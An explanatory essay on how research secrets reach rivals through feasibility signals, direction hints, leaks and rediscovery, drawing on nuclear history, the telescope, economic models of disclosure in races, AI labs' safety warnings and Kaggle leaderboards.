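# How secret AI research leaks: what rivals learn from knowing that a well-funded team is at work

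## What a research secret consists of and how it gets out

Research secrecy is the practice of keeping a result, or the way to reach it, from people outside the team that found it. Governments practise it for weapons and ciphers, and companies for products and, increasingly, for artificial intelligence. Often a team publishes nothing, guards its files and loses nobody to a competitor, yet a rival produces the same result a year or two later. Sometimes the source turns out to be a spy or a departing employee. In other cases no source is ever found, and the rival seems to have started from little more than the knowledge that a capable, well-funded team thought the problem worth working on.

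A research secret has several parts, and a team can lose any one of them while keeping the rest. The puzzle comes partly from treating the secret as a single thing that a team either keeps or loses.

### Four layers

A research secret has four layers. The outermost is feasibility, the fact that someone can achieve the result. The second is direction, the approach the team is taking. The third is the method, which is the steps, design or proof that produce the result. The deepest is tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and can't get from written instructions. A feasibility signal is any sign that a result is achievable, without information on how, and a direction signal is any sign of the approach that doesn't reveal the method.

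Suppose a small company has secretly developed a glue that sets in seawater. A diver films a harbour wall that the company mended below the waterline, and the patch holds all winter. Rivals who see the film learn that such a glue exists, but not what it is made of. Now suppose there is no film, but a port clerk notices the company buying mussels by the tonne. Because mussels cling to wet rock, a rival can guess that the company is imitating their natural adhesive, but can't tell whether the approach works.

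A thief who photographs a glue recipe gets the method. His employer follows it exactly and still makes lumpy glue, because only the foreman at the original factory can tell when to stop stirring, and he has never managed to put that into words. If the foreman changes jobs and honourably keeps the recipe secret, his new employer still benefits, because he can use the same skill to make that firm's own, quite different glue come out smooth.

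Officials who decide what to classify have long used similar divisions. Quist (1993), in *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, a chapter of a manual on US government classification, listed ten ways a disclosure can help an adversary. The list begins with the mere fact that the United States is interested in a field, continues with what is achievable and by what principle, and near the end covers detailed know-how about processes and equipment. It also includes helping a rival who already has the information, by confirming that his results are correct so that he proceeds with more confidence.

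The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, approached the subject from the side of harm. He was cataloguing the ways in which true information can do damage, and he distinguished six modes by which it travels:

- **Data:** specific content, such as a blueprint or the genetic sequence of a pathogen.
- **Idea:** a general notion without the details, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb.
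- **Attention:** a pointer to something that may already be public.
- **Template:** a process or form of organisation that others can imitate.
- **Signaling:** conduct that reveals a hidden quality of the person or body behind it.
- **Evocation:** a vivid manner of expression that stirs up some undesirable state of mind.

Data corresponds roughly to the method, and evocation has little bearing on research. Ideas and attention matter most here. A general idea may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and Bostrom added that merely showing that something is possible can make someone more likely to try to repeat it and succeed.

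Drawing attention to an idea can help a rival even when it reveals no new facts. An adversary has countless avenues to search, and anything that points to the promising ones shortens the search. The rival glue-maker may have owned every published paper on mussel adhesive for years. The clerk's remark teaches him no chemistry but gives him a reason to read them. Secrecy can have the same effect, because someone who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable and put more money into it. Bostrom presented these hazards as a typology and did not try to estimate how common or serious each one is.

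### Three routes to a match

A rival can reach the same result by inference, a content leak or independent rediscovery. Inference means working out part of the secret from visible facts such as money, hiring, silence or results. A content leak transfers the method itself, through theft, talk, staff moves, copying outputs or taking a competitor's product apart to see how it works. In independent rediscovery, the second team uses nothing from the first.

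Research secrets, unlike most others, can be rediscovered. Quist's chapter *Subjective and Objective Secrets* recounts how the physicist Louis Ridenour explained the difference to a US Senate committee in 1946. If Ridenour thinks of a number and keeps it to himself, nobody can find it out, but if he keeps secret how much uranium-235 a bomb requires, other people can still find the answer without his help.

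In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter from the early 1950s, the mathematician Norbert Wiener described how an integral equation of a type he had helped to solve came up during the Second World War in his own work and in at least two unrelated military projects. The projects had different levels of secrecy and no way of passing information to one another, so it took the equivalent of three separate discoveries to make the result available in all three. Wiener estimated the delay at six months to a year, and probably considerably more.

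Most secrets are less well protected, and the early telescope is a more typical case. The American Physical Society dates two simultaneous Dutch patent applications to October 1608 and mentions a third inventor who tried to sell an instrument at the Frankfurt fair around the same time. Google Arts & Culture's *A mass of innumerable stars* says that the authorities refused a patent because they thought the construction could not be kept secret for long, and that in those same days another spectacle-maker declared that he too knew how to build one. By April 1609 shops in Paris were selling spyglasses. The news reached Galileo in May, and he soon had a telescope of his own.

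In *The Assayer* (1623), Galileo Galilei insisted that he had heard only that a Fleming had given Count Maurice of Nassau a glass that made distant objects look near, and that he solved the problem on the first night after his return to Padua. His account may well be true, but he was answering a critic who had called the telescope his "foster child", so he had every reason to play down outside help. By the time he began, news of the invention was spreading, telescopes were on sale, and several other people had built one or said they could. We can't tell from the dates alone which of these led to any particular telescope.

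In modern cases, it is similarly hard to tell how a rival got a result. Several routes can combine, as when a rumour persuades a firm to start a project and an engineer hired two years later supplies the missing step. Identical results are weak evidence of copying when only one answer is possible, although a shared mistake or arbitrary choice does point to copying. The firms' own accounts are also unreliable, because a firm that has lost its lead would rather believe its work was stolen, and its rival would rather believe it made the discovery itself. The law strengthens both motives. *Can the Information Be Controlled by the Government?*, another of Quist's chapters, explains that companies that independently discover the same trade secret are each entitled to protection for it.

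### Lead time

Lead time is the interval between the first team's success and the first success by a rival. It is the usual measure because it requires only two dates, without any judgment about how the rival succeeded. It is also what secrecy can realistically provide, since nobody can hide a fact of nature for good. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He told Congress in 1945 that other nations could solve the project's hundreds of technical problems if they spent the money, labour and time, and that for them it was "merely a case of relative speed."

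Officials using a 1986 US Defense Department checklist, which Quist reproduced in an appendix called *Classification of Military Weapons Information*, had to judge which details of a development would help another country achieve it sooner. They also had to judge separately whether knowing about the achievement would spur that country to speed up. The first question concerns help with the work and the second concerns motive, and a good deal of later disagreement comes from confusing the two.

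Lead time alone doesn't show how much a leak helped a rival. Suppose the glue company succeeds in 2020, the diver's film comes out in 2021, and the rival succeeds in 2023. The lead time is three years whether the rival would otherwise have succeeded in 2026 or in 2023 anyway. A short lead time is therefore weak evidence of a leak unless there is some way to estimate when the rival would have succeeded without it. Budgets complicate the comparison further, as does the first team's habit of hiding the date of its own success.

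Quist argued that outsiders are less likely to rediscover a revolutionary advance than an evolutionary one, so controls on a mature technology, where the lead is usually small, work only for a short time. Bostrom conjectured that leakage might grow with the size of the lead, and that a country may be unable to keep secret more than about one generation of weapons beyond its enemy's level. Faster research would then advance both sides without lengthening the lead.

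A secret can be measured by the effort others would need to discover it, instead of the time. In 1945, the leaders of the Manhattan Project set rules for what an official public account of the bomb could contain. One rule was to release anything that 15 competent scientists could discover in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

### Is feasibility most of the secret?

Experts disagree about how much it helps rivals to learn that something is feasible. Wiener thought it helps a great deal. He argued that the most important thing a codebreaker can know is that the message is not gibberish, and that a scientist studying nature is in the same position. Once he knows that a problem has an answer, he is "some fifty per cent of his way" to it. Wiener concluded that the one atomic secret the United States might have kept was that a bomb was possible. Once that was known, he expected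 others to need only a few years, because able scientists and laboratories were widely distributed. A National Academies panel reached a similar view in 1982, writing in a passage quoted by Quist that the most important fact about a technology "is probably its very existence".

Wiener gave no derivation for his figure of fifty per cent, but the reasoning does not depend on it. When a goal may be impossible, a team finds it hard to raise money and is likely to give up at the first serious obstacle. News of a success removes that doubt for everyone at once, including funders.

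The opposing view is that the hard part is the method and the skill to carry it out. The chemist Frank Spedding wrote in 1949 that the "real secret" of the bomb was scientific and industrial know-how, above all how to make the processes work on a large scale. The concept of tacit knowledge gave this view a firmer basis. It comes from Michael Polanyi, also a chemist, who summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell."

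Michael Dennis illustrated tacit knowledge with the cyclotron, an early machine for smashing atoms, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013). Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the device. Builders elsewhere knew that it was feasible, which direction to take and much of the method, yet they often failed until one of Lawrence's students joined them. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that if weapons designers left no successors, building a bomb again would partly mean reinventing it.

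Galileo had taken the same side three centuries earlier. He granted that he might never have thought about the problem without the news from Flanders, but denied that the news made the invention any easier. He suggested that anyone who disagreed try building a flying dove or a burning mirror from the old reports that Archytas and Archimedes had made them. This is a good reply, but his own account of the telescope weakens it. He reasoned that flat glass changes nothing, a concave lens shrinks things, and a convex one enlarges but blurs them, so the answer had to be a convex and a concave lens together. The report had already given him a direction by describing the device as a glass. Elimination also favours the last remaining option only if you are sure that one of the options works, and someone without that assurance might have concluded that lenses were no use.

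The two positions are closer than they sound. Dennis judged that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme, but will probably bring more early failures, higher costs and a longer wait. That is compatible with Wiener's claim that the rival eventually succeeds. A 1977 estimate, also in Quist, falls between the two. One American warhead cost about $10 million to develop, and an adversary who knew the successful technical approach could have developed it for about $2 million. If that is right, knowing the approach would have saved the adversary about four-fifths of the cost.

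People still disagree about how much of a given problem's difficulty came from not knowing whether it could be solved and how much came from the work of solving it. If there is one obvious approach and the only question was whether it would work, news of success may be nearly all a rival needs. If success depended on an unexpected trick, the news mainly prompts more people to look for it. The balance also changes over time. Dennis described how PCR, a technique for copying DNA, at first needed a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory but was later done by a machine that anyone with some training could operate.

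### The question for AI companies

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now face this problem acutely because they withhold their methods and keep their strongest models internal while some of the results are public. In November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *AI employees sound alarm* that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they offer customers, and that people in both companies are debating whether to release future models at all. Yet an Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Keeping a model internal blocks one kind of content leak, distillation, in which outsiders train their own model on its answers, but it does not hide what the model has achieved. If Wiener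 was right, each such announcement gives competitors a large part of what the company is guarding, whereas if Spedding was right, they still have most of the work to do. The difference matters for safety as well as profit, since a lab that holds back a dangerous model gains less time if news of the model is enough to make rivals start building their own.

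## What theory says a rival can learn

How much a laboratory gains from news of a rival's work depends on what it doubted beforehand and what it does once those doubts ease. Wiener and Spedding disagreed about this in general terms. The gain can be calculated with elementary probability, at least for invented cases, and economists have also modeled teams that choose what to reveal, knowing that their rivals are watching.

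### Inferring feasibility from money and rumours

Suppose a laboratory considering a hard problem thinks there is a one in ten chance that current techniques can solve it. It then learns that a serious team elsewhere has put money into the same problem. The laboratory must now decide how much to revise its estimate.

F is the proposition that the result is feasible, and E is the evidence, the other team's decision to fund the work. P(F), the prior, is the probability that the laboratory gives to F before it hears anything, and here it is 0.10. P(E | F), the probability that the team would fund the work if the result were feasible, is assumed to be 0.60. P(E | not F), the probability that it would fund the work if the result were not feasible, is assumed to be 0.15. The team doesn't know whether the result is feasible either, but it may have an encouraging pilot experiment or a specialist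 with good hunches, so it funds feasible projects more often than infeasible ones.

Bayes' rule combines these numbers into P(F | E), the posterior, which is the probability of F in the light of the evidence:

P(F | E) = P(F) × P(E | F) ÷ [P(F) × P(E | F) + P(not F) × P(E | not F)]

With the figures above, this is 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.135), or 0.31. Out of 1,000 such problems, the team funds 60 of the 100 feasible ones and 135 of the 900 hopeless ones, so 60 of its 195 funded projects can succeed. The laboratory's estimate has tripled, but the project is still more likely to fail than succeed.

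Now suppose the laboratory hears nothing about funding but hears a rumour that someone has succeeded. Let the probability of such a rumour be 0.50 if the result is feasible and 0.02 if it isn't. The estimate rises to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.018), or 0.74. The rumour is strong evidence because it seldom arises when the result is infeasible. If the probability of a false rumour were 0.10 instead of 0.02, the same rumour would raise the estimate only to 0.36.

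Whether the laboratory should act on its new estimate of the probability that the result is feasible depends on the stakes. Suppose success is worth 100, the attempt costs 25, and the laboratory has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding if the result is feasible. The expected value of the attempt is then 80 times the estimate, minus the cost of 25.

| What the laboratory has heard | Estimate that the result is feasible | Value of an attempt | Value after the cost of 25 |
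|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 8 | −17 |
| A serious team has funded the work | 0.31 | 24.6 | −0.4 |
| A rumour of success | 0.74 | 59 | +34 |

Only the rumour is enough to justify trying, although the funding comes very close. If a laboratory had started with an estimate of 0.11 instead of 0.10, the funding alone would have been enough. A weak signal therefore changes the plans only of laboratories that were already close to trying, but if many laboratories are watching, a few of them are probably that close.

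A decision not to fund the work is also evidence. If the laboratory knows that the other team considered the problem and decided not to pursue it, it lowers its estimate from 0.10 to 0.05.

### Hype and herding

The funding was informative only because the other team knew something the laboratory didn't. Hype weakens the signal by making teams more willing to fund hopeless projects. Suppose that in a boom investors will pay for almost anything in the field, so the team funds 80 per cent of feasible projects and 60 per cent of hopeless ones. News of its funding then raises the laboratory's estimate of the chance that the project is feasible from 0.10 to only 0.13, even though the team is more likely than before to fund a feasible project.

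Herding makes it hard to tell how much evidence several funded teams provide. If a second team examines the problem independently and also funds it, the estimate rises from 0.31 to 0.64, which makes the attempt well worth making. If the second team simply copied the first, the estimate should stay at 0.31. If it copies half the time and judges independently the other half, the estimate should be 0.38. A laboratory that sees five funded teams and treats them as five independent judgments will arrive at 0.99, when the right figure may still be 0.31 because four of them followed the first. If the laboratory then funds its own team, it adds a sixth to the count that can mislead the next observer.

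Competition gives firms a reason to join before they have worked this out. *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, by Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, models firms that each have their own signal about the same risky project and compete to invest first. When the firms are alike and the winner takes everything, they compete away all the gains, and how much of their information they make public does not affect overall welfare. The laboratory's prize of 100 in the example above did not account for the possibility that someone else would claim it.

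### Where to look and when to stop

News that a result is feasible helps a laboratory decide whether to start, while a direction signal shortens the search once it has started. Suppose exactly one of 20 approaches works and the laboratory tries them in random order without repeating any. It will need 10.5 tries on average, because the working approach is equally likely to come anywhere from first to twentieth. If a direction signal narrows the field to four approaches, the average falls to 2.5.

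An unreliable hint is still useful. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the working approach is among the four hinted at, the laboratory can try those first and move on to the other 16 if they fail, which takes 4.5 tries on average. Even a hint that is always wrong adds only two tries on average, as long as the laboratory is willing to abandon it. The time a direction signal saves depends on the rival's resources. A laboratory that can afford to try all 20 approaches at once would save money from the signal but hardly any time.

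A feasibility signal also affects how long a team keeps trying. A team might initially put the probability that a result is feasible at 0.30 and make a series of attempts, each with a 20 per cent chance of success if it is feasible. Failure is more likely if the result is impossible, so each failure lowers the team's estimate. It falls to 0.26 after one failure, 0.18 after three and 0.12 after five. A team that knows the result is feasible still has a 20 per cent chance on its sixth attempt after five failures.

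The difference matters when attempts cost money. Let each one cost 4 and let success again be worth 100. An attempt is worthwhile only while the team's estimate is at least 0.20, so the doubtful team gives up after its third failure. If the result was feasible all along, there was a 51 per cent chance that three attempts would miss it. The better-informed team values every attempt at 20 and carries on until it succeeds. (The resemblance to Wiener's "fifty per cent" is an accident of the numbers, but the mechanism is the one he had in mind.)

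This assumes that what was feasible for the first team is feasible for its rival. A small laboratory that hears of a success may persist for years at something that needs a budget or a skill it doesn't have. As Spedding points out, the news also doesn't improve the chance that any single attempt will succeed.

### Raising money in front of rivals

In these examples the first team lets signals escape, but often a team has a reason to send them. *Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983) studies firms that want outsiders to know how good their private knowledge is but can convey this only in ways that also give competitors useful information. The disclosure reduces the value of the knowledge the firm is advertising. In an earlier version with the same title (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1980), the firm has a motive to disclose because it is issuing new shares to pay for its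 project.

A simple example, much cruder than their model, shows why a firm might accept this. Suppose a firm has to raise 30 by selling shares in a project that is worth 100 if its secret research is good and 50 if it is poor. Investors think the two equally likely, so they value the project at 75 and want 40 per cent of it for their 30. Owners with good research keep a stake worth 60. They could instead prove the research is good with a public demonstration, but this would encourage competitors and lower the project's value from 100 to 95. Investors would then value the project at 95, and the owners would keep 65 after selling shares worth 30. The owners gain from the demonstration as long as it lowers the project's value by less than 10.

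The pressure to give a demonstration grows once other firms have given theirs, because investors then take silence as a sign of poor research. They would value a silent firm at 50 and ask for 60 per cent of it, leaving owners with good research a stake worth only 40. These owners will accept a leak that costs them up to 30. A firm with plenty of cash, or a government programme with a secret budget, can avoid this pressure.

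Later work in accounting and economics starts from this trade-off. Most firms disclose more when investors know little about them, but Baruffaldi et al., in *Asymmetric Information and R&D Disclosure*, cite the trade-off to explain why research firms may not. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, found that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing intermediate breakthroughs. Firms may therefore be most secretive about these breakthroughs when the prize is largest, even though a large prize also attracts rivals and investors.

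### Safety warnings that hint at progress

A laboratory that discovers a danger has a different reason to speak, since other people can protect themselves only if they know about it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) opens with Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anyone who read it learned that the software needed fixing and that Anthropic had built a model that could find the flaws.

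Ding's model has two laboratories. Laboratory A has verifiable evidence that its AI system has a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish a warning. Laboratory B sees whether A has published one, then decides whether to speed up its own research. The warning contains no technical instructions or performance figures, but B can still learn from it because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often than less advanced ones.

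The model uses these quantities, with illustrative values:

- **q = 0.6** is the probability that a laboratory with a verified hazard is advanced, before B considers who chooses to report.
- **u = 0.4** is the probability of A being advanced at which B just breaks even by speeding up. If catching up with an advanced laboratory were worth 10 to B, catching up with a less advanced one were worth nothing, and rushing cost 4 (including the added risk of an accident), u would be 4 ÷ 10.
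- **K_H = 2** and **K_L = 1** are A's losses if B speeds up, when A is advanced and when it is not. An advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose.
- **b = 1.4** is A's benefit from reporting, which includes the protection it gets when defenders act and any outside reward.
- **C = 4** is the highest possible cost of preparing a report. The actual cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 4.

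If B ignores warnings, A reports whenever its cost is below 1.4, whether or not it is advanced, so 60 per cent of warnings come from advanced laboratories. That is above B's break-even point, so B would do better to speed up. But if B speeds up after every warning, an advanced laboratory would lose 2 to gain 1.4 by reporting, so it would never report. All the warnings would then come from less advanced laboratories, and B would waste its money by speeding up.

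In the only stable outcome in which anyone reports, B speeds up after half of all warnings. An advanced laboratory then expects to lose 1 from reporting, so it reports only if its cost is below 0.4, which happens 10 per cent of the time. A less advanced one expects to lose 0.5, so it reports only if its cost is below 0.9, which happens 22.5 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 laboratories with verified hazards, 60 of the 600 advanced ones and 90 of the 400 others issue warnings. The probability that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory is therefore 60 ÷ 150, or 0.4. This is B's break-even point, so B has no reason to speed up more or less often.

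Ding's general formula gives the same answer. B speeds up with probability b ÷ b†, where b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) ÷ (q − u). Here b† is 2.8. B speeds up after every warning if b is at least b†, and never speeds up if q is no higher than u.

Ding also considered rivals with different costs, where some respond to a given warning and others don't. The results are similar, so they don't depend on a company responding at random, which may seem an odd assumption.

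In the model, rewarding laboratories for reporting can also make B speed up more often. If b rises by a quarter, from 1.4 to 1.75, both kinds of laboratory report a quarter more often, and B speeds up after 62.5 per cent of warnings instead of 50. Total accelerations therefore rise by 56 per cent. The share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories stays at 40 per cent, so an official who checked only the number and quality of the reports would see nothing wrong.

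Warnings can still make everyone safer. Ding assumed that A suffers from the same accidents as B, and showed that, without outside rewards, voluntary warnings lower the risk of an accident, because A would not pay to issue a warning that made one more likely. The result no longer holds if somebody else pays A to report, or if the warning protects A's customers while the faster race endangers other people. In one of Ding's numerical examples, a modest subsidy reduces the risk of an accident further, but a large enough one makes the warnings harmful on balance.

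Warnings reduce accident risk more when laboratories can also report to defenders confidentially. In the same example, B speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings when laboratories can report only in public. Adding a confidential channel cuts that to 8 per cent and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large, although the channel reaches fewer defenders. Advanced laboratories can now avoid B's attention with little loss. If B often sped up after public warnings, they would all report privately, and the only public warnings left would come from laboratories B has no reason to race. The example assumes that confidential reports never leak.

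The theoretical model considers only the hint that a warning gives, leaving out everything else a company publishes. Anthropic's announcement also included benchmark results, which let competitors see directly how well its AI model performed. Ding accepts that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. There is better evidence that laboratories respond to such news in OpenAI's own report that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

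### When a lead puts rivals off

News of progress can also make a rival give up. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms competing for one patent, which requires two successive breakthroughs. Each firm chooses how hard to work, and extra effort becomes steadily more expensive. Neither can see the other's progress, but a firm that has made its first breakthrough can prove it without giving away any technology. Kocourek's examples include a video of a working prototype and SpaceX's rocket launches.

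When a firm learns that its competitor has made a first breakthrough, it works less if it has not yet made its own, because it now thinks it is less likely to win. If it has already made one, it works harder, because it now knows that the two are level. Revealing a breakthrough is therefore risky, since the firm doesn't know whether its competitor has made one too. Once a firm has revealed its breakthrough, its competitor will always keep its own progress secret, so the first firm has to compete without knowing where the other stands.

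Whether a firm reveals a first breakthrough depends on how difficult the research is. Kocourek expressed difficulty as a single number, which rises with the cost of effort and the firm's impatience and falls with the patent's value. Above about 0.17, firms reveal the breakthrough at once, because the competitor will probably stay behind for a long time. Below about 0.11, they never reveal it, because the competitor will soon catch up. In between, each firm would like the other to reveal first, and both choose at random whether to do so. Equivalently, firms reveal at once if a firm with no competitors, starting from nothing, could expect a profit of less than 26.3 per cent of the patent's value, and never reveal if it could expect more than 34.8 per cent. Kocourek obtained these thresholds by computer, not by a general proof.

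The longer a firm in this model hears nothing, the more confident it becomes that its rival has secretly made a first breakthrough. If it hasn't made one itself, it becomes discouraged and works less. The firm never becomes certain, because a rival that had been one step from the patent for so long would probably have won it by now.

Kocourek later wrote a 2026 paper of the same title with Eugen Kováč. According to Ding, it works out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing its research. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (2025) applies related reasoning to a leading firm that announces a pending patent application to influence what a follower does.

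This doesn't contradict the earlier examples, because Kocourek's firms never doubt that the patent is attainable. The 2021 paper acknowledges that revealing a breakthrough might show rivals that a problem can be solved, but deliberately leaves that effect out. In the model, a firm can learn only about its position in the race from news of a success.

### Races that can end in disaster

If the technology is dangerous, a rival's response affects more people than the two competitors. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that compete to build a powerful military technology and divide their effort between performance and safety. A state that puts more effort into safety is less likely to win but, if it wins, is less likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides equally. A state that loses to a careful rival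 still gets some benefit, though less if the two are bitter enemies.

The results depend heavily on "decisiveness", which is how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. In the model, a state that leads by 0.1 has a 52 per cent chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 65 per cent if it is 6 and 99 per cent if it is 50. Both states stay careful when luck largely determines the winner, because cutting corners gains little, but they have a strong reason to neglect safety when a tiny lead decides the winner.

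Emery-Xu and colleagues compared races in which each state knows only its own capability with races in which both capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, states that discover a wide gap compete less and the leader can be careful, but states that discover they are close sacrifice safety to get ahead. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's level of safety is proportional to its lead. With enmity at 0.9 on a scale up to 1, a lead of 0.9 allows complete safety, a lead of 0.45 leaves an even chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 makes disaster 90 per cent likely.

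In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. In an earlier model, Armstrong and colleagues found that publicity was more dangerous between bitter enemies, but they assumed that the better performer always won. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that the race is never more dangerous if the states don't know even their own capabilities, because a state that can't tell whether it is behind has less reason to gamble on catching up.

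Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples are less persuasive than their mathematics. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race with private information and a large apparent gap. They treat the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, as the opposite case, in which public information showed that the two sides were close and the United States hurried to catch up. But Sputnik went up in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, and American officials were reacting to both at once, so it is hard to separate their responses.

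A laboratory may also need to know whether a rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers firms that advance a technology with a shared risk of disaster. When the risk is high compared with the profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms can't reliably tell whether their rivals have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm keeps going in the hope that the others will quit first. Hiding progress may keep rivals from joining a race, but secrecy can also prolong the race if rivals can't tell that a firm has stopped.

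### Whether news attracts or deters

The models' predictions differ mainly because the rivals in them begin with different doubts. The laboratory in the first example doubted that the result was feasible, so news of success could encourage it. Kocourek's firms had no such doubt and could learn only that they were behind.

A real rumour of success usually affects both beliefs, and the first example can include both with one more number. Let s be the share of the prize left for a laboratory that starts after hearing the rumour. For the laboratory that began with an estimate of 0.10, an attempt is now worth 59 times s, so it should start if s is above about 0.43. A laboratory that was already sure of feasibility valued an attempt at 80 before the rumour and values it at 80 times s afterwards. If half the prize is left, the doubtful laboratory joins the race, and the confident one's expected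 return falls from 80 to 40.

The size of s depends on the kind of prize. The second company to build a useful product can still sell it, but the second team to prove a theorem gets little credit. Even in mathematics, though, the prize is still open if another team is only rumoured to be close and hasn't published a proof.

Ding's result depends on the same condition, because B chases an advanced laboratory only while it still has a chance of taking part of the market. Ding notes that if the lead were insurmountable, news of progress would discourage B, and advanced laboratories would have a reason to advertise their progress instead of hiding it. Ding also describes a 2026 working paper by Shao, Wu and Zhang, in which a milestone shows both that a result is feasible and that the leader is further ahead. In their model, firms disclose the milestone when deterrence is the stronger effect.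 Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, studied a similar ambiguity using data on drug trials. The hypothesis was that a competitor's interim success could either deter or encourage a firm, depending on the competitor's strength.

These assumptions also affect which announcements outsiders see. If firms disclose progress mainly when they expect it to discourage competitors, firms with secure leads will publish a disproportionate share of milestones. Rivals will respond weakly to those announcements, which will make learning that something is feasible look less helpful than it is. Rumours and accidental leaks are better evidence in this respect, because the first team didn't choose them for their effect on rivals.

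## Experiments on solving a problem that others are known to have solved

An experimenter can avoid that bias by choosing at random who hears the news. Ideally, people of similar ability would all get the same hard problem, but only some would learn that somebody had already solved it. Nobody would learn anything about the method, so any extra successes in the informed group would measure how much it helps to know that a solution exists. The experimenter could also falsely tell another group that an unsolved problem had been solved, to measure how much effort such news can waste.

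Nobody appears to have run an experiment on whether knowing that others have solved a research problem helps people solve it. The closest studies either have no comparison group or change something else besides whether people know that the problem has been solved.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. Four countries had such weapons, and American analysts worried that an unspecified "Nth" country might be next. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the records of the project that the US government has declassified.

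Livermore began with two recent physics PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. The physicists could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers, but they had to avoid classified information. All three held clearances for nuclear secrets, because any weapon design they produced would be secret by law as soon as they wrote it down.

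The committee supervising the physicists communicated only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer with "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), when the physicists wanted to run a test, they described it on paper, and weapons designers whose names they didn't know calculated the result and sent it back. A small country would have had to run those tests itself.

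Livermore expected the work to take a year. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) dates it from May 1964 to April 1967, and the total effort was about three person-years. The physicists acknowledged that they could have completed a simpler type of weapon much sooner, but they found the harder one more interesting and thought it had more potential. Two Livermore reviewers said that a government in a hurry might have chosen differently.

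Nobody built the weapon, and the project ended with a "hypothetical test". Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing officials without knowing whether their design would have worked. After their last briefing at Livermore, James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the summary report, told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima. A State Department notice also described the design as workable. The experts behind this verdict were well qualified, but outsiders can't check their reasons.

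Government reviewers removed the report's main conclusions, most of the design, the chronology and the whole bibliography. They also removed the substance of two passages, one on what the physicists already knew about weapons and another on possible security leaks they had noticed at the laboratory and in print. Without these passages, it is hard to tell how much the team relied on public sources. The physicists also wrote their own report in December 1966. In correspondence published by MuckRock, a website for public-records requests, an official said the government had found this report but would need a long time to declassify it.

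Dobson later said that the team's big advantage over the wartime bomb designers was that "we knew it could work". The team's own account mentions this advantage in the same sentence as the large technical literature published since 1945. The project shows that knowing a bomb was feasible and having the public literature were together enough for these physicists to produce a design, but not how much each contributed. To separate the two, Livermore would have needed a second team that had read the literature but had never heard of Hiroshima, which was impossible by 1964.

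The three physicists were also unusually able. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and put these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Nautilus concluded that the real obstacle for a new nuclear country is material, not know-how, but a paper design leaves out the manufacturing know-how that Spedding stressed. Frank told officials that understanding is much harder to pass on than blueprints.

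### Contests with visible scores

Online programming contests have comparison groups, and many show entrants how well their rivals are doing but not what methods they are using. On Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a set of data, a public leaderboard displays every team's score during the contest. The AI researcher François Chollet has said that when scores have been stuck for a long time and one team leaps ahead, several others often reproduce the breakthrough soon afterwards, without knowing how the first team did it. *On Really Trying*, an online collection of stories about motivation, quotes his remark.

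If Chollet is right, seeing a score on a leaderboard can help other teams a great deal, even without any details of the method. But Kaggle teams also talk to one another, and a sudden jump sometimes comes from a flaw in the contest data that many people can find once they suspect it is there. People are also more likely to remember jumps that other teams matched than jumps that no one matched.

Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, examined 57 Kaggle contests with an average of 894 teams and prizes averaging about $30,000. They compared the number of submissions shortly before and after any entry that raised the best score by at least 0.01. Submissions fell by about 2 per cent overall, but teams that finished in the top ten submitted about 5 per cent more and the others about 4 per cent less.

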